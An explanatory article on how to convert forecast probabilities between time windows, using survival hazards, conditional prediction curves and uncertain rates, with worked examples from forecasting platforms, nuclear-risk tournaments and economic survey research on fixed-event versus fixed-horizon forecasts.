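# Updating rolling forecasts when older evidence covers different time spans

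## What a rolling forecast asks, and why old evidence does not fit it

A rolling forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is within a fixed length of time from the present, such as the next 12 months. The forecaster updates it at regular intervals, and each update moves the window forward, so a forecast made in January covers January to December, and the next one, made in February, covers February to the following January. Analysts use rolling forecasts to follow risks that persist from year to year, such as an armed clash in a disputed sea.

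The available evidence often covers a different window from the rolling forecast's. It may be an earlier forecast with a deadline, a survey about the next ten years, or a count of past events. Before using it, a forecaster has to work out what it implies for the current window and whether it still holds.

### Rolling and fixed-date probabilities

Let T be the date on which the event happens, t the date of the forecast, and h the forecast horizon, which is the length of future time the forecast covers. The rolling probability is

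P(t < T ≤ t + h | T > t).

This is the probability that the event happens after today but no later than h from now, given that it has not happened yet. If the event can happen more than once, T is the date of its next occurrence.

The fixed-date probability, P(T ≤ D), uses a window that ends on a calendar date D instead of a moving date. A forecaster who answers at date t again takes as given that the event has not happened by t. The timeline below shows both windows in months from today, with D at month 18 and a rolling window that always covers 12 months.

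```
Month                 -6        0         6         12        18        24
At -6: fixed date     |=======================================|
       rolling        |===================|
At  0: fixed date               |=============================|
       rolling                  |===================|
At  6: fixed date                         |===================|
       rolling                            |===================|
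At 12: fixed date                                   |=========|
       rolling                                      |===================|
```

At month −6, the fixed-date window is twice as long as the rolling one. The two windows coincide at month 6, and only then should a forecaster automatically give the same answer to both questions. At month 12, only six months remain before the deadline, while the rolling window extends to month 24.

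Economists draw the same distinction for quantities such as inflation. In *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, Yetman (2018) uses "fixed event" for forecasts of one outcome, such as inflation in 2017, that are published every month as the year approaches. "Fixed horizon" forecasts always look the same distance ahead. Fixed-event forecasts are useful for tracking reactions to news because the outcome stays the same, so a change in the forecast must come from a change in expectations. This inference doesn't hold for an event with a deadline, whose probability can fall merely because less time is left. A fixed horizon is generally better for comparing one month's expectations with another's. Yetman notes that central banks mostly use fixed horizons when they collect inflation forecasts, and that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand switched to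 them in 2011.

### The RAND rolling question format

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a crowdsourced forecasting programme that collected about 200,000 forecasts on geopolitics, technology and policy before it closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and later to the research organisation RAND. In August 2021 the Foretell team introduced a "rolling risk" format for yes-or-no questions. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) gives two reasons for the format, both based on experience with a question about whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea.

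The original question had a deadline of September 30, 2020, but Foretell had no special interest in that date and wanted to measure the general level of risk. Because the deadline was fixed, a 10% forecast made on July 1 covered three months and one made on September 15 covered two weeks, so the later forecast implied a much higher risk per week. A reader cannot interpret such a forecast without knowing when it was made, and the platform cannot simply average forecasts from different dates into a consensus.

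Foretell had earlier solved this by fixing both ends of the window in the future and closing the question before the window opened. One version covered September 1, 2021 to February 28, 2022 and closed on August 31. All forecasts on that version were comparable, but the team had to write a new question for each period, and by August 2021 the team was on its fourth version. Forecasters started afresh each time and could not easily see the forecasts on previous versions.

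The rolling format uses one permanent question about "the next six months". The window starts with the month after the forecast, so a forecast made on August 17 covers September to February, and the question effectively changes on the first of each month. (This departs slightly from the definition above, since it leaves out the rest of August.) The platform scored each forecast separately, once its six months were over or the event had happened.

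One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire upon another …* (2021), a rolling question that ran until September 2022 and drew 197 forecasters. The crowd's forecasts for the first six monthly scoring periods were 18%, 13%, 16%, 16%, 14% and 15%. Each covers a window of the same length, so a reader can compare them directly and see that the estimated risk barely changed. The last entry is 2%, for a scoring period that ran from mid-February to the closing date. The record includes no reason for the drop, but the dates suggest one. A six-month window that began in March ended with August, and the question closed on September 1. Forecasters in the final months may therefore have been answering a question with a deadline again, with very little time left.

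The same question also shows how reissuing loses history. Its introduction lists the final consensus on three earlier versions as 11%, 14% and 14%. One of the 14% figures is for the version that covered the second half of 2021, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived page for that version shows a final crowd forecast of 9%. The gap may come from a difference in how the platform combined individual forecasts. Either way, someone who wanted to reuse the old consensus would first have to find out which figure was right.

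### Survival probability and hazard

Two quantities from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, make it possible to compare windows of different lengths. The survival probability S(u) is the probability that the event has not happened by date u:

S(u) = P(T > u).

The survival probability starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard λ(u) is the rate at which the event happens at date u if it has not happened before, meaning the conditional probability that it happens in a very short interval after u, divided by the length of that interval.

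Suppose a forecaster has 100 comparable cases. The event happens in 20 of them during the first year and in 8 more during the second. The survival probability is 0.80 after one year and 0.72 after two. For a case still open at the start of the second year, the probability of the event during that year is 8 out of 80, or 10%, not 8%. If the hazard was constant through the second year, it was about 0.105 per year.

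Both kinds of forecast are calculated from ratios of survival probabilities. The rolling probability is 1 − S(t + h)/S(t), and the fixed-date probability at date t is 1 − S(D)/S(t). In the example, a forecaster at the start would put the probability of the event by the end of year two at 28%. A year later, if the case is still open, the forecaster would put it at 10%, having learned only that the event did not happen in the first year.

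### Kinds of older evidence

A forecaster's own past forecasts are usually the easiest older evidence to interpret, because the forecaster knows their dates and may remember the reasoning. Other people's forecasts come with less context and in mixed formats. For example, a January 2024 list from the RAND Forecasting Initiative includes both rolling questions about Iran and Israel "in the next six months" and a fixed-date question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public in 2023.

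Event records are counts of how often something happened over a past period. For example, several forecasters on the South China Sea question analysed how often such clashes had happened before. A record like this may cover several decades, so the forecaster has to convert it into a rate before applying it to the next six months.

Surveys collect many people's judgements at one time, and the designer chooses the span those judgements cover. Some inflation surveys, for instance, cover the current and next calendar years. Yetman points out that the horizon for the current year shrinks from 12 months in January to one month in December, although the question's wording stays the same.

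Trend data are measurements of a quantity over time. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It differs from a forecast horizon, which is a length of future time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Trend data contain no probabilities, so the forecaster has to extend the curve, decide what level would count as the event, and judge how far future values could depart from the curve.

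### Three faults of old evidence

Old evidence can be a poor guide to today's question because it covers a different time span, because the world has changed since, or because newer evidence already includes it. These problems need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because in each case the old number looks out of place beside the new ones.

A forecaster who answered the South China Sea question on August 17, 2021 and returns to it in November is forecasting a different window. The August answer covers September to February and the November question covers December to May, so the two windows share only three months. The August answer may still be sound for its own window, but the forecaster needs to restate the old probability for the new window, with an explicit assumption about the hazard. Giving the old answer less weight would not fix the mismatch. For example, averaging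 a 24-month probability of 30% with a 12-month probability of 10% gives 20%, which is not a probability for any particular window.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the assessment's main estimate, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's own composite of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecaster who fitted a trend to the scores up to October 2025 and now wants to project the next 12 months has no span to convert, because a yearly growth rate already suits a 12-month question. But that rate is stale evidence, since it describes growth before the speed-up, and the forecaster should give it less weight.

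How much less weight the older evidence should get is a matter of judgement, because the estimated acceleration depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. The old trend would still be a good guide if the acceleration were 1.1 times, but badly out of date if it were 2.9. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

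**Evidence already contained in newer evidence.** The text of the rolling South China Sea question included the consensus on the earlier versions. Suppose a forecaster read that the consensus was 14%, did some research, and settled on 16%. An analyst who then averages 16% with the old 14% counts the earlier consensus twice, and pulls the forecast back towards a number the forecaster had already taken into account. This is a mistake even if the old consensus is neither wrong nor out of date. The analyst should leave it out of the average, or include only whatever part of it the newer forecast did not use.

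The problem also arises with measurements. When METR (2026) revised the set of tasks behind its time horizons, it removed 15 of the 170 old tasks and added 73 new ones, so 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set come from the old one. Some of those 155 have new definitions or new estimates of how long they take people. A forecaster who treats the old and new measurements of the same model as independent would overstate how much evidence there is, because the two sets share most of their tasks.

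### The running example

Suppose today's question is how likely an event is to happen within the next 12 months. The only older evidence is a forecast from six months ago that gave the event a 30% chance of happening within 24 months. It has not happened yet. In the timeline above, the top bar shows the old forecast, from month −6 to month 18, and the rolling bar that starts at month 0 shows today's question.

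The old window includes six months that have already passed and ends six months after today's window does. The old forecast fixes the ratio S(18)/S(−6) at 0.70, but today's question depends on S(12)/S(0), and the old forecast doesn't determine either of those survival probabilities. If its author expected all of the risk to fall between today and month 12, the matching answer today is 30%. If the author expected all of it before today, or all of it after month 12, the answer is 0%. Without an assumption about how the hazard is spread over the 24 months, the old forecast only places today's probability between 0% and 30%.

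Facts outside the forecast determine whether the other two faults are present. If something in the past six months changed the process behind the event, the 30% deserves less weight even after a correct conversion. If a colleague offers a new 12-month estimate today, the forecaster needs to know whether the colleague started from the same 30%.

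## Converting a probability from one time span to another

The running example still lacks an assumption about how the hazard behaves over the old 24-month window. With that assumption, a forecaster can calculate the probability for any 12 months inside the window.

### From hazard to probability

Cut the window from date a to date b into many short intervals of length Δ. If the event has not happened by the start of an interval, it happens during that interval with a probability of about λΔ, where λ is the hazard at that moment. The probability that it doesn't is about 1 − λΔ. A case that gets through the whole window without the event has to get through every interval in turn, so the probability of no event is the product of all these terms. For very short intervals, 1 − λΔ is almost equal to exp(−λΔ), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The result is

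S(b)/S(a) = exp(−H(a, b)),

where H(a, b) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve between a and b. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses the same relation to study how long things last.

Unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards add up across successive windows. The forecaster therefore converts a probability p into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), works out what share of it belongs to the new window, and converts that share back into a probability. Only the choice of share involves judgement. In the running example, the cumulative hazard for the 24 months is −ln 0.7, or 0.357.

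### A constant hazard

If the hazard is constant, 12 of the 24 months carry half of the total. Half of 0.357 is 0.178, and 1 − exp(−0.178) is 16.3%. The same calculation without logarithms is 1 − 0.7^(1/2), because two equal years must each have a no-event probability whose square is 0.70. In general, a probability p over a window of length w becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(h/w)

over a window of length h.

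Halving 30% gives 15%, which is slightly too low. Two successive years at 15% give a two-year probability of only 27.8%, because the second year's 15% applies only to cases where the event didn't happen in the first. The error is negligible for rare events but grows as the probability rises. A 2% probability over two years converts to 1.005% over one, while 90% converts to 68.4%, compared with the 45% that halving gives. Keeping the original 30% would be a bigger mistake, since that is the probability for two years.

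Health economists routinely make this conversion because their models move patients between health states in cycles of fixed length, while published risks cover other time spans. The lecture *Rates & Probabilities* gives an example for a model with three-month cycles. A child under six has a 10.8% probability of receiving a new diagnosis of elevated blood lead within 12 months, which the constant-hazard formula converts to 2.8% per cycle. According to the lecture, simple conversions no longer apply if the hazard changes over time.

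If the hazard is constant, the probability for the next 12 months is the same however long a case has been open. In the running example, today's 12-month probability is therefore 16.3%, even though six months have passed since the old forecast.

### Rising hazards and deadlines

If the hazard instead starts at zero on the date of the old forecast and rises in proportion to time, the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. This might suit an event that can happen only after several earlier steps. A quarter of the two-year cumulative hazard then falls in the first year and three quarters in the second. The same 30% implies a probability of 1 − 0.7^(1/4), or 8.5%, for the first year and, if the event hasn't happened by then, 1 − 0.7^(3/4), or 23.5%, for the second.

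Today's window runs from 6 to 18 months after the old forecast, so it covers the middle half of the old window rather than either of these years. If the hazard rises or falls in a straight line, half of its area lies there, and the probability is again 16.3%. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the direction of the risk and still get today's number right, but only because today's window is centered in the old one.

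For some events, nearly all the risk comes just before a deadline. *Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, gives the example of debt ceiling negotiations, where neither side wants to give way early. The post puts perhaps 10% of the total probability in the first eleven months of a year, 35% in the last two weeks excluding the final day, and 55% on the final day.

Suppose the running example has a similar shape, with a tenth of the 30% spread evenly over the first 22 months and the rest in the final two. The probability of the event within the next 12 months is then only 1.6%, although the probability that it happens by the old end date is 29.4%. In six months, the rolling window will reach that date and the rolling probability will be 28.8%. Someone who follows only the rolling forecasts might think new evidence caused this jump, when the only change is that the window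 has reached the old end date.

### Conditional prediction curves

A forecaster can work out in advance how a fixed-date forecast should move if the event doesn't happen and no news arrives. The result is a conditional prediction curve. It gives the probability at each later date t, using only what the forecaster knew at the original date s and the fact that the event has not happened by t. With a deadline D and a constant hazard, an original forecast p follows

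1 − (1 − p)^((D − t)/(D − s)).

In the running example, a probability of 30% at month −6 becomes 23.5% today, 16.3% at month 6, 8.5% at month 12 and zero at the deadline in month 18.

The curve shows how much of a change in the forecast comes from the shorter time left and how much comes from news. If the original forecaster now gives 23.5%, their view of the risk has not changed. If they repeat 30%, they now think the hazard is a third higher, because they expect the same cumulative hazard in 18 months instead of 24. An analyst can also use such curves to convert forecasts from different dates to a common date before combining them.

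For other shapes, the forecaster can use a Weibull hazard, which is proportional to u^(k−1), where u is the time since some starting point. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The straight-line rise above is the case k = 2. If u starts at the date of the old forecast and the old window has length w, the curve becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(1 − (u/w)^k).

With k = 2, the old forecast is still 28.4% today and 23.5% at month 6, so it falls slowly at first and quickly near the end. A forecaster can plot the curve for several values of k and choose the one that best matches their beliefs, or calculate k from a second forecast. The curve also depends on when the hazard began to rise. If the rise began ten years before the forecast, the hazard would change proportionally much less over the two years after the forecast.

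A rolling question needs two points on the curve. If c(t) is the value of the curve at date t, the probability for the next h months is

1 − (1 − c(t))/(1 − c(t + h)).

Under a constant hazard, the values for today and for month 12 give 1 − 0.7653/0.9147, the same 16.3% as before. This calculation rolls the old forecast forward using only the passage of time and a stated hazard model. The table applies it to five hazards, all consistent with the original 30% over 24 months. Each entry is a 12-month rolling probability, given no event so far.

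| Hazard over the old window | At month −6 | Today | At month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 1/2) | 22.3% | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Rising in a straight line (k = 2) | 8.5% | 16.3% | 23.5% |
| Rising faster (k = 3) | 4.4% | 13.5% | 26.8% |
| Concentrated before the deadline | 1.6% | 1.6% | 28.8% |

The original 30% doesn't determine which row is right, so the forecaster has to choose based on how the event comes about. *Decay Functions* recommends a constant hazard unless the question has a clear structure that suggests otherwise, because this assumes the least about timing. That is a sensible default for events like earthquakes, but the last row shows that it can be badly wrong for a negotiation.

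The same post updates a forecast by subtracting the probability assigned to the time that has already passed. This is a reasonable approximation for unlikely events, but it omits dividing the result by the probability that the event would not have happened by now. Suppose the probability of a debt-ceiling deal was 70% at the start of the year, with 55% of that on the last day. If there is still no deal on the last morning, subtraction leaves 38.5%. Dividing by 68.5%, the probability of reaching that morning without a deal, gives the correct answer of 56.2%.

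### When the rate itself is uncertain

The calculations so far assume the level of the hazard is known. But a forecast of 30% over two years may reflect a firm belief in one rate, or an average over several rates because the forecaster does not know which is correct. These two cases give different probabilities when converted to another time span.

Allen Downey's *Hazard and Survival* (2024) answers a question from someone whose tumour had a 2% chance per year of turning malignant. If the 2% is known and constant, the chance of no malignancy after 20 years is 67%. Downey then supposes that the 2% is an average, that half of patients have a yearly chance of 1% and half have 3%, and that patients do not know which group they are in. The chance for the first year is still 2%. If the tumour stays benign that year, the odds that the patient is in the low-risk group rise to 99 to 97, so the chance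 for the second year is 1.99%. By the fifth year it is 1.96%, and the chance of no malignancy after 20 years is 68%.

The difference arises because the forecaster has to average the survival probabilities, exp(−λt), rather than the rates. The average of exp(−λt) over several possible rates is always higher than its value at the average rate. Long stretches without the event are therefore more likely than they would be if the rate were fixed at that average, and the gap grows as the possible rates spread out.

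In Downey's example the gap is one percentage point, but it can be much larger. In *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, David Johnston extends an annual probability of nuclear war to 100 years by two methods. The first treats the annual probability as known and constant. The second, an exchangeable model, starts from the same probability but treats it as uncertain and lowers it as years pass without a war. Johnston first uses 5% a year, a deliberately high figure, to make the difference clear. The chance of a war within 100 years is then 99.4% by the first method and 83% by the second. With more realistic inputs, it is 76% by the first method, which corresponds to about 1.4% a year, and 57% by the second.

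For the running example the conversion goes from a long window to a shorter one. A convenient way to express uncertainty about the rate is an exponential prior, a distribution that makes low rates the most likely and high rates progressively less so. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertainty of this kind to explain why people discount delayed rewards less steeply as the delay grows. As *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) shows, the average of the survival curves under this prior is

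S(t) = 1/(1 + mt),

where m is the mean of the prior. To match the old forecast, 1/(1 + 24m) has to equal 0.70, so m is 1/56 per month and S(t) is 56/(56 + t). The first 12 months then get 12/68, or 17.6%, and the second 12 months get 12/80, or 15.0%, given no event in the first. The first figure is higher than 16.3% because uncertainty about the rate moves some of the risk towards the start of the window. For today's window, which follows six quiet months, the answer is 12/74, or 16.2%.

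As a check on Johnston's result, the same formula with a mean of 5% a year gives a 1/6 (16.7%) probability of 100 years without a war, close to the 17% from the exchangeable model.

The exponential prior also links forecasts to event records. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a formula for the probability of no event in the next t years, after n events in a fixed observation period of T years:

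(1 + t/T)^−(n+1).

If n is zero and T is 56 months, this becomes 56/(56 + t). So a forecaster with an exponential prior who gives the event a 30% chance over 24 months has the same beliefs as someone who applies this rule after observing 56 months without the event.

Sevilla and Erdil designed the formula to replace Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event in the next trial as (n + 1)/(N + 2) after n events in N trials. The rule's result depends on how long a trial is. After ten years without an earthquake, it gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade if each trial is a decade, but 11/21 if each trial is a year. The new formula gives 1/2 whatever unit of time is used. Sevilla and Erdil caution that their formula does poorly if there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event and the observation period has been short.

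The correction for uncertainty depends on the prior, which the 30% does not determine. Ord considers a prior that makes every rate from zero to some maximum equally likely. Fitted to the running example, it gives 16.8% for the first 12 months. Ord also shows that a forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall while the hazard itself rises. This can happen when the hazard grows as a power of time but its scale is unknown, because each month without the event is evidence against the higher values.

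Over two years these differences are small compared with those between rows of the table, so the forecaster should think about the hazard's shape first. Over a century the uncertainty can matter more. Johnston suggests that the known-rate calculation works well for a 100-year forecast if there is much more than 100 years of data, and that forecasters should be wary of it if there is less. A reader of the post asked how to convert an expert's 100-year forecast into an annual risk. Johnston proposed treating the forecast as a noisy measurement of the 100-year risk in an exchangeable model, but didn't know how much noise to assume.

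### What a second forecast adds

If the same person makes a second forecast on the same day with a different end date, the two forecasts divide the cumulative hazard into two known parts. If the old forecast's maker had also given 10% for the first 12 months, the probability for the second year would be 1 − 0.70/0.90, or 22.2%, however the hazard varied within each year. A Weibull hazard that fit both forecasts would have a k of about 1.8, which would mean the forecaster expected the risk to rise.

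Even this pair is not enough to answer today's question, because today's window covers part of each year. Answering it requires one forecast for the first 6 months and another for the first 18. If these were 5% and 22%, for example, today's 12-month probability would be 1 − 0.78/0.95, or 17.9%.

Forecasts of the same outcome over several time spans can show whether its annual hazard changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports results from a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast the same outcomes by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 88 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions, gave median probabilities of 0.5%, 1.83% and 4% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Counting from the end of October 2022, when the forecasts closed, these imply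 annual hazards of about 0.06% through 2030, 0.07% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.04% from 2051 to 2100. For human extinction, or a fall in population below 5,000, the medians were 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074%, which imply a hazard about ten times as high after 2050 as before the end of 2030.

Converting the 2100 forecasts to 2030 with a constant hazard gives 0.43% for a catastrophe, close to the stated 0.5%, and 0.0077% for extinction, nearly eight times the stated figure. A constant hazard therefore fits the group's catastrophe forecasts well but its extinction forecasts badly. The implied hazards are rough, because the median forecasts for 2030 and 2100 may come from different people.

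### Windows that run past the old end date

By month 12, the old forecast in the running example covers only the first half of the rolling window. Under a constant hazard, the probability for those six months is 8.5%. The 12-month probability stays at 8.5% if the risk then disappears, rises to 16.3% if the hazard stays the same, and reaches 23.5% if it doubles. The old forecast contains no direct information about the second half, so the forecaster needs a separate reason to choose among these assumptions and should state the choice alongside the result.

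Keeping the same hazard is reasonable if the conditions behind the risk are likely to last, as when two navies keep patrolling the same waters. It is a poor assumption for a risk that comes from a single transition. A comment on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes this point about Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Most of that estimate comes from AI, which the comment describes as a "step risk" (one that comes from passing through a change) rather than a "state risk" (one that lasts as long as some condition does). Applying this century's rate to later centuries would count the same transition several times.

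Converting a probability to a much longer time span raises another problem when the rate is uncertain. Ord notes that some of the resulting distributions of waiting times have such long tails that their average depends on durations far beyond any data, and a process missing from the model could cut those durations short. The median is less sensitive to this, but Ord still advises caution about extreme percentiles because the pattern may hold only within a limited range.

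## What economists found when they converted survey forecasts

Economists often convert forecasts of growth and inflation from one time span to another. For example, the firm Consensus Economics asks forecasters every month for growth and inflation in the current calendar year and the next. Researchers and central banks usually want a forecast for the next 12 months, which in most months includes parts of both years. Some surveys ask the same people about both kinds of time span, so economists can check a converted forecast against the one those people gave.

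### Overlap weighting

The common shortcut for forecasting the next 12 months is to average the forecasts for this year and next year, weighting each by how many of those months fall in that year. At the end of September, three of the next 12 months fall in this year and nine in the next. If forecasters expect inflation of 2% this year and 4% next year, the shortcut gives 3/12 × 2% + 9/12 × 4%, or 3.5%.

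*Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts* (Knüppel and Vladu, 2016) lists eleven studies that used this method. The method requires only a calendar, but it assumes that inflation is spread evenly within each year. Suppose prices rose at an annual rate of 1% through September and forecasters expect 5% for the rest of the year. The forecast for the whole year is about 2%, but the next 12 months include only the last three months of this year, when the expected rate is 5%. If next year's 4% is spread evenly, the 12-month forecast should be about 4.25%.

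The way many surveys define annual inflation makes this problem worse. Consensus Economics asks for the change in the average price level from one calendar year to the next. A price rise this December affects only one of the 12 months in this year's average, while a rise in January affects all of them. Price changes from October to December therefore carry only about 4% of the weight in this year's inflation rate. The rest is on price changes that had already happened by the end of September, some of them in the previous year. In next year's rate, the 12 months that the user wants carry about 71% of the weight.

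### Knüppel and Vladu's weights

Knüppel and Vladu also average the two forecasts, but they choose the weights that bring the result as close as possible to the forecast people would have given for the next 12 months. Let x be that 12-month forecast, f₁ the forecast for this year and f₂ the forecast for next year. If w is the weight on this year, the error is (x − f₂) − w(f₁ − f₂). The expected squared error is smallest when

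w = Cov(x − f₂, f₁ − f₂) / Var(f₁ − f₂).

All three forecasts are approximately weighted sums of monthly growth rates, some already observed and some forecast, so the formula requires only the variances and covariances of those rates. To calculate them, Knüppel and Vladu assume that monthly growth varies around a constant average, either independently each month or with some carry-over from the month before. They also assume that forecasters make the best possible predictions and know inflation up to the previous month and GDP up to the previous quarter.

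The difference from overlap weighting is greatest in January, when the next 12 months are exactly the current calendar year and overlap weighting relies entirely on this year's forecast. But if growth is independent from month to month, the best weight on that forecast is zero. Suppose inflation ran at a steady 5% last year and forecasters expect a steady 2% from now on. This year's average price level will be about 3.4% above last year's because of increases that have already happened. Next year's forecast is 2%, which is also the right forecast for the next 12 months.

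The table shows the weights on the current year's forecast when the target is growth from the current quarter to the same quarter a year later. These weights assume that monthly growth rates are independent.

| Survey month | Overlap weighting | Best weight, inflation | Best weight, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| June | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| September | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
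| December | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

In all four months, using next year's forecast alone would be close to the best choice. The negative weights arise because next year's rate still includes some of this year's past inflation, and subtracting a little of this year's forecast removes part of it. With forecasts of 2% for this year and 4% for next year, the September weight for inflation gives about 4.1% instead of 3.5%.

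Consensus Economics also collects quarterly forecasts in these four months, which give a true 12-month forecast for comparison. Knüppel and Vladu used data up to 2015 for 12 countries and the euro area. On average, the mean squared error with their weights was 0.42 times that of overlap weighting for inflation and 0.38 times for GDP growth. The improvement was largest in June, when the squared error was about a fifth as large for inflation and a tenth as large for growth. In December the two methods did about equally well, because overlap weighting also relies on next year's forecast by then.

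The assumption about monthly growth is easier to defend for inflation than for GDP. When Knüppel and Vladu estimated the carry-over in inflation from the data, the results hardly changed. Price (2016), discussing the paper in *Approximating fixed-horizon forecasts using fixed-event forecasts*, questioned setting the carry-over to zero for GDP, since a monthly estimate of British GDP shows a significant amount. Price still considered overlap weighting "far from OK" and had only minor reservations about the alternative. Knüppel and Vladu (2025) published a journal version under the same title, and their replication data (2024) include code for calculating weights for other pairs of forecasts.

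### BIS Working Paper 700

In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Yetman tested overlap weighting on individual forecasters' responses to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1990 to early 2017. Participants forecast inflation for separate quarters as well as calendar years. Yetman combined four of a person's quarterly forecasts into a true 12-month forecast and compared it with an overlap-weighted average of the same person's calendar-year forecasts.

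The annual forecasts in this test compare the fourth quarter of one year with the fourth quarter of the year before, so they avoid the problem with average price levels described above. When the 12-month window matched a calendar year, no conversion was needed, and the two figures differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average because of rounding and inconsistent answers from some forecasters. For other windows, the average difference was about 0.2 to 0.3 points, or roughly 10% of the inflation rate.

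The errors were largest around recessions. For 2001, the median converted forecast was 0.6 points above the median true forecast, and the middle halves of the two distributions did not overlap. Gaps were similar in size for 2007–09, with the converted forecasts too high in 2007 and 2008 and too low in 2009.

Conversion also distorted properties that economists use to study central banks. The variance of the converted forecasts differed significantly from the true variance in nine of 16 comparisons, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Extreme forecasts were usually less common after conversion. Persistence, or how closely one year's forecast follows the previous year's, was significantly wrong in about half the cases. Economists often read high persistence as a sign that people doubt the central bank's inflation target. The error in persistence was also larger in the second half of the sample,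 so economists using converted forecasts could find a change in credibility that never happened.

Yetman's partial remedy assumes that near-term forecasts follow recent inflation, while longer-range forecasts stay closer to a fixed anchor. It gives more weight to next year's forecast, as Knüppel and Vladu's method does. It reduced the average absolute error by 13% and the average squared error by 21%, but did little to change persistence.

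Disagreement between forecasters is also hard to recover. Knüppel and Vladu found that both sets of weights understated it, and that overlap weighting understated it by about twice as much as the other set. This year's forecast consists largely of published data that everyone shares, so giving it more weight makes forecasters appear to agree more than they do. The weights captured changes in disagreement over time better than its level, and for GDP growth the two methods tracked those changes about equally well.

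### Combining whole distributions

The Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks participants how likely growth and inflation are to fall within various ranges. In *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) developed a way to combine these probabilities into a distribution for a fixed horizon. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* published the paper in 2024.

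The method first averages the participants' probabilities and fits a smooth curve to the average for each calendar year. It then mixes the two curves. If the current year's distribution has weight w, the combined probability that the outcome is no higher than y is

F(y) = wF₀(y) + (1 − w)F₁(y),

where F₀ and F₁ are the corresponding probabilities from the distributions for this year and the next. The weight can differ between quarters, but the weight on the current year cannot rise as the year goes on.

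Ganics and colleagues choose the weights by calibration. For each past outcome, they calculate the probability that the combined distribution gave to a value no higher than the outcome. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of these probabilities are below 0.1, half are below 0.5, and so on. The chosen weights bring the probabilities as close as possible to this even spread. Neither of the original distributions has to be well calibrated.

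The surveys ran from the third quarter of 1981 to the first quarter of 2020. Ganics and colleagues estimated the weights on a moving window of 60 quarters and forecast year-on-year growth and inflation four quarters beyond the latest data. They tested the forecasts on 90 later outcomes, from 1998 to 2020. The combined distributions passed the calibration tests for both growth and inflation, while overlap weighting passed only for growth. The 90% ranges for growth still contained only 77% to 81% of outcomes, so calibration was poor in the tails.

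The new weights improved calibration but brought little improvement in accuracy. On a score that compares the whole distribution with the outcome, they were slightly better than overlap weighting for growth and slightly worse for inflation, but neither difference was statistically significant. Ganics and colleagues also scored the probability that inflation would be 1% or less. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The new weights scored about 0.123 and overlap weighting about 0.114. This difference was statistically significant, although they urge caution because such low inflation was rare. Weights that improve calibration across a whole distribution can therefore make the probability of one event less accurate.

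For inflation, the calibration method put almost all the weight on the current year's distribution because the survey's distributions for next year were badly calibrated. Knüppel and Vladu got the opposite result, but they were trying to reproduce what forecasters would have said about the next 12 months, whereas Ganics and colleagues were trying to match what later happened. Knüppel and Vladu's approach is better suited to a user who wants to know what forecasters believe, even if those beliefs have a poor record.

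Mixing can also produce a distribution that no forecaster intended. In the second quarter of 2009, the combined distribution for growth had two peaks because the outlooks for 2009 and 2010 were so different. Ganics and colleagues note that forecasters might not have given two peaks if the survey had asked them directly about the next four quarters.

### Leaving the forecasts unconverted

Another option is to keep each forecast for its original year and estimate its likely error. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, model the error as a function of the forecast's distance, in weeks, from the end of the target year. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts of annual GDP growth for 1991 to 2022, made by ten institutions up to two years ahead. Because the data have only about 2.5 forecasts for each exact distance, the method also uses errors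 from similar distances and assumes that uncertainty does not fall as distance grows. In the simplest version, errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation rises with distance along an S-shaped curve.

For German forecasts made in mid-September, one version of the method gives an 80% range of ±0.34 percentage points for the current year and ±2.01 points for the next. News reports often print the two forecasts side by side, although the second is far less certain.

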